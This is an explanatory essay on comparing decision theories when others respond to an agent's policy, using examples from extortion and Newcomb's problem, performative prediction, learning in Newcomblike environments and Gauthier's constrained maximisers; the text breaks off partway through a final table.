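# Ranking decision theories when other agents adapt to them

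## Why the problems an agent meets depend on its decision theory

A decision theory is a general rule for picking an option in any decision problem. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, which agree about most everyday choices but disagree when somebody else has predicted the choice. A common way to compare them is to work out what a follower of each rule would do in a set of problems and add up the payoffs. This assumes that followers of every rule face the same problems. The assumption can fail because other people often decide whom to approach, and with what offer or threat, based on what they know about how each person makes decisions.

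An extortionist demands money for not carrying out a threat, when carrying it out would also hurt the extortionist. Suppose one has compromising letters about two neighbours, Paul and Ruth. Publishing the letters would expose her too, so she writes only to people she expects to pay. The whole town knows that Paul pays when threatened and Ruth refuses, so she sends a demand to Paul but not to Ruth. A test that compared how they handle extortion by giving both the same demand would miss the main effect of Ruth's refusing, which is that she rarely gets one. The town knows part of each neighbour's policy, which is the full list of what an agent would do in each situation it might meet.

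### Four decision theories

The standard case for telling the theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual version. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left when the agent chooses between taking box B alone ("one-boxing") and taking both boxes ("two-boxing").

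Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the agent does now changes what is in box B. If q is her probability that the million is there, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000q and that of two-boxing is $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT follower takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she gets only $1,000.

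An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. News that she had one-boxed would mean a 99% chance of the million, worth $990,000 on average. News that she had two-boxed would mean a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, worth $11,000 on average, so she one-boxes. Treating acts as news can also leave her worse off. In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard formulation of EDT, she gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving it up doesn't lower her risk of cancer.

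Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best if it occurred everywhere someone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare an accurate predictor to a second calculator doing the same sum, because the two answers match although neither causes the other. An FDT follower therefore lets the prediction vary with her choice. Like the EDT follower, she calculates $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. In the smoking problem she smokes, because the lesion doesn't run or predict her decision procedure. FDT's weakness is that it requires her to suppose that a mathematical function has outputs other than its actual ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason about this.

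Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT follower finds the policy that looks best from her prior, before any observation, and then follows it whatever she observes. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, she computes for every mapping f from inputs to outputs

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability she gives to that history if she implements f. She picks the f with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f(X). The difference from EDT shows when box B is transparent as well, and the predictor fills it only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT, looking at the million, take both boxes. A UDT follower leaves the $1,000,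 because a policy of leaving it is what makes a full box likely. FDT followers do the same, and Yudkowsky and Soares in fact prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies.

### Judging theories by results

One-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers. The dispute is over whether that counts in favour of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does. They measure a theory by "utility achieved", the average utility we would expect a follower to collect if she faced the problem repeatedly. They also argue that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that loving parents had to hide from their children.

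Lewis (1981) replies for two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million either already awaits the agent or does not, so she has no choice between taking it and leaving it. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that one-boxers are rich because of their opportunities rather than their decisions. He then constructs a problem in which he claims that EDT followers end up poorer than CDT followers although both have the same opportunities. Ahmed, in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, answers that the example could describe four different decision problems, and that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each.

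Ruth's case challenges Wells's distinction because her opportunities depend on how she decides. She too does well because of which problems she does and doesn't meet, so a defender of Paul could attribute her success to opportunity and not count it. But if the test is meant to evaluate a way of deciding, it is hard to see why it should exclude the effects of deciding that way on an agent's opportunities.

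*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) proposes an "experimental approach" that tests decision theories much as pharmacologists test drugs. The experimenter varies one thing, controls for everything that does not depend on it, and records the average result. The experiments are thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, if the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more every time. If the experimenter varies the theory instead, the prediction changes with it, so people whose theory tells them to one-box tend to get the $1 million. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether acts or theories should be the independent variable. He favours theories, and he idealizes by assuming that every subject has accurate beliefs and unlimited time to compute.

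Greene also says that a test of an act begins when the agent can perform it, and a test of a theory begins when the agent can adopt it, with all consequences counted from then on. On a strict reading, Ruth's undisturbed mornings count, since they result from how she decides. Similarly, researchers testing a mosquito repellent would miss the infections it prevented if they looked only at how malaria patients fared. Yet Greene compares theories one problem at a time, by their average payout in each. He does not ask how often a theory's followers would face that problem.

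Any average over several problems needs weights. In an exchange about which problems a decision theory should have to handle, Wei Dai suggested looking for the theory that offers the best trade-offs on the actual distribution of decision problems that people, or their AI systems, can expect to face. This problem distribution describes how often an agent meets each decision problem. If a share μ(p) of problems is of type p, and a follower of theory T earns u(T, p) on that type, the score of T is Σ μ(p) · u(T, p). Wei Dai saw no need to accept a theory that does well on some problems and badly on the rest. Given two theories with opposite strengths, one could build a third that identifies the problem and then applies whichever of the two suits it. That works as long as the problems an agent meets don't depend on its theory. But an extortionist who can predict what a follower of the combined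 theory would do will use that prediction to decide whether to send her letter. If the follower identifies the problem only after the letter arrives, it is too late to influence her decision.

### Fair problems

Critics of judging decision theories by their results can always invent a world that punishes a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards people who follow the rule of picking the alphabetically first option and punishes everyone else. Getting rich in that world is no reason to adopt the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win in every such world, and they restrict their claim for FDT to fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on the reasoning that produces it. They also require that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that only her behaviour in the problem at hand count. They consider Newcomb's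 problem fair because the predictor responds to whether the agent would one-box, regardless of why.

Greene draws nearly the same distinction in different terms. A case is theory-extensional if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and theory-intensional if they do. A case in which a demon kills people for using CDT is theory-intensional. Greene excludes it, because holding the deaths against CDT would be like preferring a placebo to a flu drug after someone poisoned all the patients on the drug.

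The line between fair and unfair problems is less clear than these examples suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which the organizer owns a copy of one FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Payoffs depend only on actions, yet that follower always loses while others may win. They regard the game as unfair to her and say they cannot yet state in general how to correct for it. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, goes further in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that a defender of CDT would call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot control. He finds no independent standard by which FDT does better across fair problems.

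Even a precise definition of fairness would allow cases of extortion. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call the Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and in this version she predicts perfectly. Her decision depends only on whether the target would pay once blackmailed, not on why. The case is therefore fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense and theory-extensional in Greene's. Yet she blackmails followers of CDT and EDT, who would pay, but not followers of FDT, who would refuse.

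The extortionist may choose her target by the theory he endorses without making the case unfair. Suppose she has read an essay in which he defends CDT, and infers that he would pay. She uses the theory only as evidence of how he will behave, and would treat any other likely payer the same way, so the reference to it is not essential in Greene's sense. Likewise, if two theories give the same advice, anyone who cares only about behaviour will treat their followers the same way. The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts the FDT and UDT style of reasoning, which developed largely on the forum LessWrong, as cooperation with one's past self. It does not change the recommendations, so someone who refuses to pay on those grounds is as poor a target as any FDT follower.

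Fairness is a property of individual problems, so even if we discard every unfair problem, we still don't know how often a follower of each theory meets the rest.

The comparison also depends on where the problem begins. If it begins after the extortionist has made her demand, Ruth, who refuses, does worse than Paul, but if it begins before the extortionist has picked her target, Ruth will probably never receive a demand. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) by the philosopher William MacAskill, Abram Demski argued that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He calls this the "construction" and wants to score agents on how they deal with the construction. It fails for some theories because their followers never get into the situation, which Demski counts as a possible merit of those theories.

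Schwarz accepts that agents known to follow FDT face less blackmail, and that an engineer designing an agent for lifetime success should take this into account. But he prefers to judge decision theories by their results over a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and by that test he expects selfish CDT followers to do better in general than selfish FDT followers. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is the better one. It measures how well a theory handles problems once they have arrived, but somebody choosing a theory to live by also needs to know which problems will arrive.

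### When the world depends on the theory

MacAskill objects to ranking theories by results because the answer "depends crucially on what the world is like". He would hope that a daughter who might carry a cancer-causing gene follows EDT, but if he knew she didn't carry it, he would hope she follows CDT. In a world where people burn FDT followers at the stake, he would hope she follows anything but FDT. He adds that restricting the claim to fair problems helps little while nobody can define that class or say why it is interesting.

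The objection alone does not refute Wei Dai's proposal. It means that a ranking depends on facts about the world, and that different theories will win in different worlds. The gene is equally common among followers of every theory, so a researcher could survey the population, enter the gene's frequency in μ, and compute the scores. This does not work for the burnings, because people are burned for the theory they hold, but a fairness condition excludes those cases. The condition does not exclude the extortionist, even though she also reacts to her targets.

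MacAskill describes a friendlier form of the same dependence in his alternative to FDT, which applies CDT's standard separately to acts and to kinds of person. He writes that defecting against a partner can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be, for instance if one's chances to cooperate depend on having cooperated before, or if others can tell what sort of person one is. In such a world a researcher cannot find μ first and score the theories afterwards, because followers of different theories meet problems at different frequencies. MacAskill asked which theory does best given what the world is like, but it is harder to say what "best" means if what the world is like depends on the theory.

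## Computing the problems that each theory brings on itself

One can still compare theories whose followers meet different problems by working out a separate distribution for each theory. This takes five steps:

1. List the theories, and work out what a follower of each would do in every problem that might come up.
2. State what the responders know. A responder is another agent whose treatment of the decision-maker depends on what it knows or predicts about her theory. An extortionist may have watched her target for years, or she may know only what share of the town tends to pay.
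3. Write the response rule, which is the mapping from what a responder knows about a theory to what the responder does.
4. Derive each theory's induced distribution, which is how often its followers meet each problem because others know something about their theory.
5. Score each theory on its own induced distribution.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a precise form of the response rule. In the paper, a decision problem includes a "dependence function", which takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for each other party whose behaviour depends on hers. If the function returns her own policy unchanged, the other party is in effect her copy. For an extortionist, it would return a probability of sending a threat. The function takes a policy, not a theory, which is enough in fair problems.

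Wei Dai's proposal leads to the score

V(T) = Σ m(p) · u(T, p),

where m is the problem distribution μ from the earlier formula, the same for every theory. The five steps lead instead to

V*(T) = Σ m_T(p) · u(T, p),

where m_T is the distribution that T induces. Someone who changes her theory can now change her score in two ways, by acting differently in the problems she meets and by meeting different problems.

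### Payers and refusers

Suppose the extortionist with the compromising letters considers each of her neighbours once a year. A neighbour she threatens loses $100 if he pays. If he refuses, she publishes the letters and he loses $1,000. A year without a threat costs him nothing. The town knows who would pay and who would refuse, and she threatens known payers in 90% of years and known refusers in 2%. She threatens refusers only by mistake, so the 2% depends on how accurately she predicts. For simplicity, assume there are only two theories, one whose followers always pay and one whose followers always refuse.

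Payers lose an average of 0.9 × $100 = $90 a year, and refusers lose an average of 0.02 × $1,000 = $20. Paying therefore scores −90 and refusing scores −20 when each is evaluated on the distribution of problems it brings on itself.

Now hold the distribution fixed and score both theories on it.

| | Threats in 90% of years, as payers meet them | Threats in 2% of years, as refusers meet them |
|---|---|---|
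| Paying | −90 | −2 |
| Refusing | −900 | −20 |

Paying scores higher in both columns, and would in any other. If threats come in a share t of years, paying scores −100t and refusing scores −1,000t. Averaging over the town gives the same ranking. With equal numbers of payers and refusers, threats come in 46% of years on average, so paying scores −46 and refusing scores −460. No fixed mix of the two kinds of year puts refusing ahead, even though the refusers in this town are $70 a year better off.

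The result also shows that a theory can fail to come out on top even if it never does worse than its rival in any problem. A payer does better than a refuser in a year with a threat and equally well in a year without one, but this guarantees that the payer comes out on top only if each kind of year has the same weight for both theories.

Refusing scores higher than paying only if the extortionist threatens refusers less than one tenth as often as payers. If she threatens payers at rate a and refusers at rate b, payers lose an average of $100a a year and refusers lose $1,000b, so refusing scores higher when b < a/10. With payers threatened in 90% of years, the break-even rate for refusers is 9%. The one tenth is the cost of paying divided by the cost of a refused threat, so the more damaging the threat is, the more refusing must reduce the rate of threats to be the better policy. If publication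 cost $10,000, a refuser threatened in 2% of years would lose an average of $200 a year, compared with $90 for a payer threatened in 90% of years, and paying would be better.

Suppose instead that the extortionist is worse at telling people apart and threatens refusers in 20% of years. Refusing then scores −200, compared with −90 for paying. A reputation for refusing still prevents more than three quarters of the threats that a payer would get, but the remaining threats do too much damage for refusing to be worthwhile.

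The rerun also shows why one can't replace "refusing" with "FDT" or "UDT". A CDT follower who has received a letter pays, whatever the threat rates are. A UDT follower who believes that the town reads policies correctly refuses if refusers get threats in 2% of years, but pays if they get them in 20%. UDT's recommendation depends on the response rule, so anyone who changes the rule in step 3 has to redo step 1.

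### Stable and optimal theories

A theory is stable if no rival beats it on the distribution it induces. The optimal theory is the one with the highest V*, where V* is a theory's score on the distribution it induces. In the table, comparing the entries within a column tests for stability, and comparing the top left entry with the bottom right tests for optimality.

In the original example, paying is stable because, on the distribution that payers induce, paying scores −90 and refusing would score −900. Refusing isn't stable because, on the distribution that refusers induce, refusing scores −20 and paying would score −2. Refusing is still optimal, since refusers score −20 and payers score −90. If refusers are threatened in 20% of years, paying is both stable and optimal.

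The −2 is the result for someone who has Ruth's reputation for refusing but would secretly pay. Nobody in town does better, but this lasts only while the town believes he would refuse. If the town finds out, he moves to the payers' column and loses $90 a year. Whether he should switch from refusing to paying depends on whether his reputation will change too. The stability test assumes that it won't, and the optimality test assumes that it will.

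Newcomb's problem has the same structure. One-boxers earn $990,000 on average, but taking both boxes would earn $991,000 on the distribution they face. Two-boxers earn $11,000 on average, and switching to one box would earn only $10,000 on their distribution. Two-boxing is therefore stable, but one-boxing is optimal because one-boxers earn more when each group faces its own distribution. Lewis's defence of two-boxing compares entries within a column, which holds the distribution fixed.

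### Performative prediction

Researchers in machine learning ran into the same distinction when they studied forecasts that change what they forecast. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the response with a distribution map D. For each predictive model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people use θ to make decisions. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution,

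PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on a data point Z. Put theories in place of models, m_T in place of D(θ) and utility in place of negative loss, and minimizing performative risk becomes maximizing V*. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it induces.

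Even in a mild case, the stable forecast may not have the lowest mean squared error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To use illustrative numbers, suppose a forecaster picks θ and announces a chance of heads of 0.5 + θ for marked coins and 0.5 − θ for unmarked ones. The true chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, so a more extreme forecast makes the coins more biased. The only stable choice is θ = 0.25, where she correctly announces 75% for marked coins. But θ = 1/3 has a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. She then announces 83% for marked coins when the true chance is 77%, but the coins' greater bias makes them easier to predict, and this outweighs the inaccuracy.

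A natural way to cope with a shifting distribution is to re-fit: collect data under the current model, find the model that does best on those data, switch to it, and repeat. A forecaster who begins by ignoring her own influence announces 70% for marked coins. Re-fitting takes her to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, closing in on the stable 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that re-fitting converges to a unique stable model if

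ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each re-fit multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so when that factor is below 1, repeated re-fitting brings them to the same model. If any one of the three assumptions fails, re-fitting may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, the re-fitted forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

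Somebody who counts how often she gets threats and adopts the best policy for that frequency is also re-fitting. Suppose she starts as a known refuser and gets a threat in 2% of years. Paying is the best policy at that frequency, so she becomes a payer. People in the town notice, and she starts getting threats in 90% of years. Paying is still best at that frequency, so she remains a payer. She chose the best policy at each step for the problems she was meeting, but her losses have risen from $20 a year to $90.

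Newer results make stability much easier to reach. A single stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to compute, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow the forecaster to pick at random from several models. They use "no-regret" learning algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing with equal probability among the models such an algorithm has produced gets closer to stability as the algorithm runs, however the data depend on the model. In the jumping-forecast case, a forecaster can choose with equal probability between a number just above one half and a number just below it. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed forecast does noticeably better on them. Randomizing doesn't help the refuser, though, because paying beats refusing at every threat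 rate above zero, and therefore on any blend of the two distributions.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ measures how strongly convex the loss is, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound guarantees little when L is large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stable classifiers that have the highest performative risk of all, even though the data respond weakly.

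Optimality is also harder to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that testing whether a model is stable requires only the distribution it induces, while confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every rival model would do on the distribution that rival would induce. A town in which everybody pays can establish from its own records that paying is stable. To find out whether refusing would be better, it needs to know how often the extortionist would threaten refusers, and it has no refusers to observe. *Outside the Echo Chamber* first builds an explicit model of the distribution map and then looks for the best classifier. The five steps follow the same order, with the response rule in step 3 serving as the model of the distribution map. Someone unsure of the rule would need to assign probabilities to several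 possible rules.

### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error while others respond to their policy. Its opening example is a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same way throughout, and careful driving looks better because the drop in accidents outweighs the slower trips. Once careful cars are common and everyone knows how they behave, other drivers start cutting them off, so the cars face a different distribution of traffic from the one in the trial.

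Bell and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of this kind of learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. In their Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the next state can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. A game-theoretic model would have the other players give their best response, but people sharing a road with a self-driving car may have a crude idea of its policy and react to it badly. To allow for such cases, Bell and colleagues let the dependence on the policy take any form.

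The learners keep an estimate of the reward that each action brings in each state. They mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, and they explore less over time. If a learner settled on a policy under which some other action would bring more reward, its occasional exploration would raise its estimate for that action until it changed its policy. Bell and colleagues use this to prove that a learner whose estimates become accurate can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Such a policy uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows it, so ratifiability for actions is roughly equivalent to stability for theories.

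In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability x of one-boxing. One-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 for every x. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. However, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so a learner that converges earns 5 a round instead of the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

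The optimal policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, goes to the city where he expects to find the man. The man does best by choosing each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which being caught in Aleppo is less bad. The best policy in that version is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and learners reliably found it if they shifted from exploring to exploiting slowly enough.

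A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but learners may fail to reach it. One common type of learner always gives nearly all its probability to whichever action currently looks best. It never settles in Death in Damascus because it can't give the two cities equal probability. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. A second common type of learner, which does randomize, drifts away from that policy whenever it comes near, and they prove that it almost surely never converges. They also simulated learners in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers the payoff by ten times as much as a win raises it and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. The learners kept moving through the three moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues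 suspect that these learners never settle but have no proof.

The payer and refuser example fits this model. Even a known refuser gets an occasional letter, and each time she experiments with paying she loses $100 instead of $1,000. If she learns from what follows each letter, she will end up a payer. She can also get stuck as a payer if she instead judges whole policies and changes hers a little at a time. Suppose her annual chance of a threat rises in a straight line from 2% to 90% as her probability of paying rises from 0 to 1. If she always pays, she loses $90 a year. If she pays nine times in ten, the chance of a threat falls to 81%, but a letter now costs her $190 on average, so she loses about $154 a year. If she pays half the time, she loses $253. She loses less than $90 only when her probability of paying is close to zero, so small changes will lead her to conclude that paying is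 best. Perdomo and colleagues show that performative risk can have this shape, worst in the middle, even when the loss is well-behaved and the data respond weakly.

She could still find the better policy by evaluating complete policies, including ones far from her own. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws this lesson from the results of Bell and colleagues. A related field, performative reinforcement learning, extends performative prediction to agents that act over many steps. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier algorithms in that field for reaching only suboptimal stable policies because they relied on re-fitting, and calls for an algorithm that finds the optimal policy.

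One also cannot always find a stable policy over many steps. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the requirement that the environment respond continuously and allows the agent to randomize over policies. The agent can then always get as close as it likes to local stability, where it cannot gain from small changes to what it does in the states it actually reaches. But the definition of a stable theory requires global stability, where the agent cannot gain by switching to any other policy in the environment that its current policy induces. Mandal gives a case in which every mixture of policies misses global stability by more than a fixed amount. Someone who ranks theories by whether they are stable could therefore find that none are.

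### How agents come to face a problem

The induced distribution depends on how people get into each problem, which descriptions of decision problems often leave out. Demski asks for a "construction" that supplies this information. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he applies the idea to Bomb, the case MacAskill emphasizes most in arguing against FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. According to FDT, the agent should take Left. MacAskill finds this absurd because the agent can see the bomb and knows exactly what each choice will bring.

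Demski asks how often people with each policy see a bomb. People who would take Right see one almost every time and pay $100, while people who would take Left see one once in a trillion trillion times and otherwise keep their money. Before the prediction is made, taking Left is the better policy unless the agent would give more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning. Demski compares someone who objects to the rare disaster to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that it was a bad bet.

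Those odds don't matter for MacAskill's question, which is what to do once you see the bomb. But a ranking of theories that starts every agent in front of the bomb gives a trillion-trillion-to-one accident the same weight as a near certainty.

Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the predictor's simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the real agent can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. With this plan, she almost always pays nothing and never burns. FDT and its rivals then no longer disagree, because they can all recommend taking Right on seeing the bomb.

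MacAskill also objects to judging choices from the agent's prior. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches and has since found out that she prefers hummus. If we judge her choice from her prior, she should apparently choose avocado. Demski replies that we should use the prior to judge policies, which can respond to information. The best policy is to choose whichever filling she turns out to like.

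Followers of some theories can never face certain problems. If the extortionist predicts perfectly, as in the Mechanical Blackmail, she never threatens a refuser. A payoff table can still list −1,000 for a threatened refuser, though that event cannot happen. Any fixed distribution that includes threats counts this loss against refusing, but the refusers' own distribution gives it no weight. Perfect prediction also makes refusing stable, because every policy scores 0 in a world without threats, so no rival does better. Paying is stable too, so stability doesn't rank the two policies. V* ranks refusing higher, because refusers lose nothing and payers lose $100 every time the extortionist threatens them.

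In other cases the description contradicts itself. Take Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, and a highly accurate predictor who fills box B only if she predicts that the agent will one-box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an agent whose rule is to one-box only when box B is empty makes every prediction false. He takes both boxes if she fills box B, and only box B if she leaves it empty. Meacham, whom they cite, bars agents from following such rules. That is a poor basis for a ranking, because it would exclude a theory when the fault is in the problem. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have the predictor predict what the agent would do if he saw a full box. This prediction depends on his rule rather than on his eventual choice, so it can be accurate for any agent. An agent with the problematic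 rule then finds box B empty nearly every time, and one can score him like everyone else.

### When a fixed distribution is harmless

If responders treat followers of every theory alike, every m_T is the same and V* reduces to V. This is usually also the case for problems that arise from weather or disease. Similarly, Perdomo and colleagues point out that in forecasting, the stable model, the optimal model and the ordinary best fit coincide when the distribution map is constant. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds to its movements and not to its policy. One can hold the distribution fixed for the part of a situation that doesn't respond to policy and compute m_T for the rest.

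Responders may also know too little to treat agents differently. If the extortionist knows only that half the town pays, she can't threaten payers more often than refusers. A newcomer should then take the threat rate as given and pay, since paying costs a tenth as much as refusing. That advice is sound for one newcomer whose choice nobody will notice, but it may be bad for the whole town, because if everybody follows it, the extortionist will learn that everybody pays.

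A fixed distribution can still rank theories correctly when there is some discrimination between them. Let R be the difference between the best and the worst payoff in any problem. Suppose that moving at most a share d of the problems from one type to another turns each theory's induced distribution into m. Using m then misstates each theory's score by at most dR, so a theory that leads by more than 2dR on m also leads when each theory is scored on its own distribution. If the extortionist threatens payers in 50% of years and refusers in 48%, take m to be threats in 49% of years. Then d is 0.01, R is $1,000 and 2dR is $20. Paying leads by $441 on m, so it also leads on the theories' own distributions. At the original rates of 90% and 2%, the midpoint is 46% and 2dR is $880. Paying leads by only $414 on that distribution, and refusers are ahead on the theories' own distributions.

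## Cooperators who choose partners by what they can predict

A reputation for paying attracts extortionists, but also people with something to offer. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described such an offer in 1984. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and she has no money on her. The driver who stops cares only about money and is good at reading people. He will take her to town only if he expects her to fetch the money and pay him once they arrive, when nothing can force her to. Decision theorists call the case Parfit's hitchhiker.

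In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. A CDT follower who reaches town keeps her money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT follower also keeps hers, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Followers of FDT and UDT pay, because the driver's prediction depends on what they would do in town.

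The driver therefore rescues payers 99% of the time and non-payers 1% of the time. Payers lose $10,990 on average and non-payers $990,000. As in the extortion example, assuming the same fixed chance of rescue for both types gives the opposite ranking, here because non-payers keep their $1,000. If the driver is equally accurate about both types, that opposite ranking is wrong once he is right more than about 50.03% of the time, because the fare is so small compared with the value of a life.

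The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar problem that David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is safe, so he stays at home and both lose their crops. If he could see that his neighbour would return the favour, he would help.

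### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The driver judges the traveller, who has no reason to judge him, but in most dealings each side has to judge the other. The usual model of such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him given what the others are doing, so he defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she believes share her disposition, provided the terms are close to fair, and defects against everyone else. Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u₂ for mutual cooperation, u₁ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited,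 with u₂ greater than u₁. Let r be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers.

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the argument that Gauthier has to answer. Let r be the proportion of cooperators. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from each cooperator he meets and u₁ from everyone else, so he averages r + (1−r)u₁. A constrained maximiser gets u₂ from cooperators and u₁ from everyone else, so she averages ru₂ + (1−r)u₁, which is less. Gauthier objects that this assumes both meet the same partners behaving in the same way, when constrained maximisers cooperate only with each other. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, the straightforward maximiser has no one to exploit and always gets u₁, so the constrained maximiser does better if there are others like her to meet.

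People are not that easy to read, so Gauthier also considers a "translucent" population, where others can identify a person's disposition with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for a cooperator while he recognises her disposition and exploits her. In all other cases, both defect and get u₁.

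A constrained maximiser's average is then

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1−r)qu₁.

The middle term is her gain from successful cooperation, and the last is her loss from exploitation. A straightforward maximiser's average is

u₁ + rq(1 − u₁),

since he does better than u₁ only when he exploits someone. Requiring the first average to be larger and dividing through by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

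p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1−r)u₁/(r(u₂ − u₁)).

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what cooperators gain. The second comes from the harm cheats do to cooperators, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. With u₂ = 2/3 and u₁ = 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r, so p has to be more than 3 times q if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 11 times q if a tenth are.

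Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, a ratio of 8. The averages are as follows.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.330 | 0.340 |
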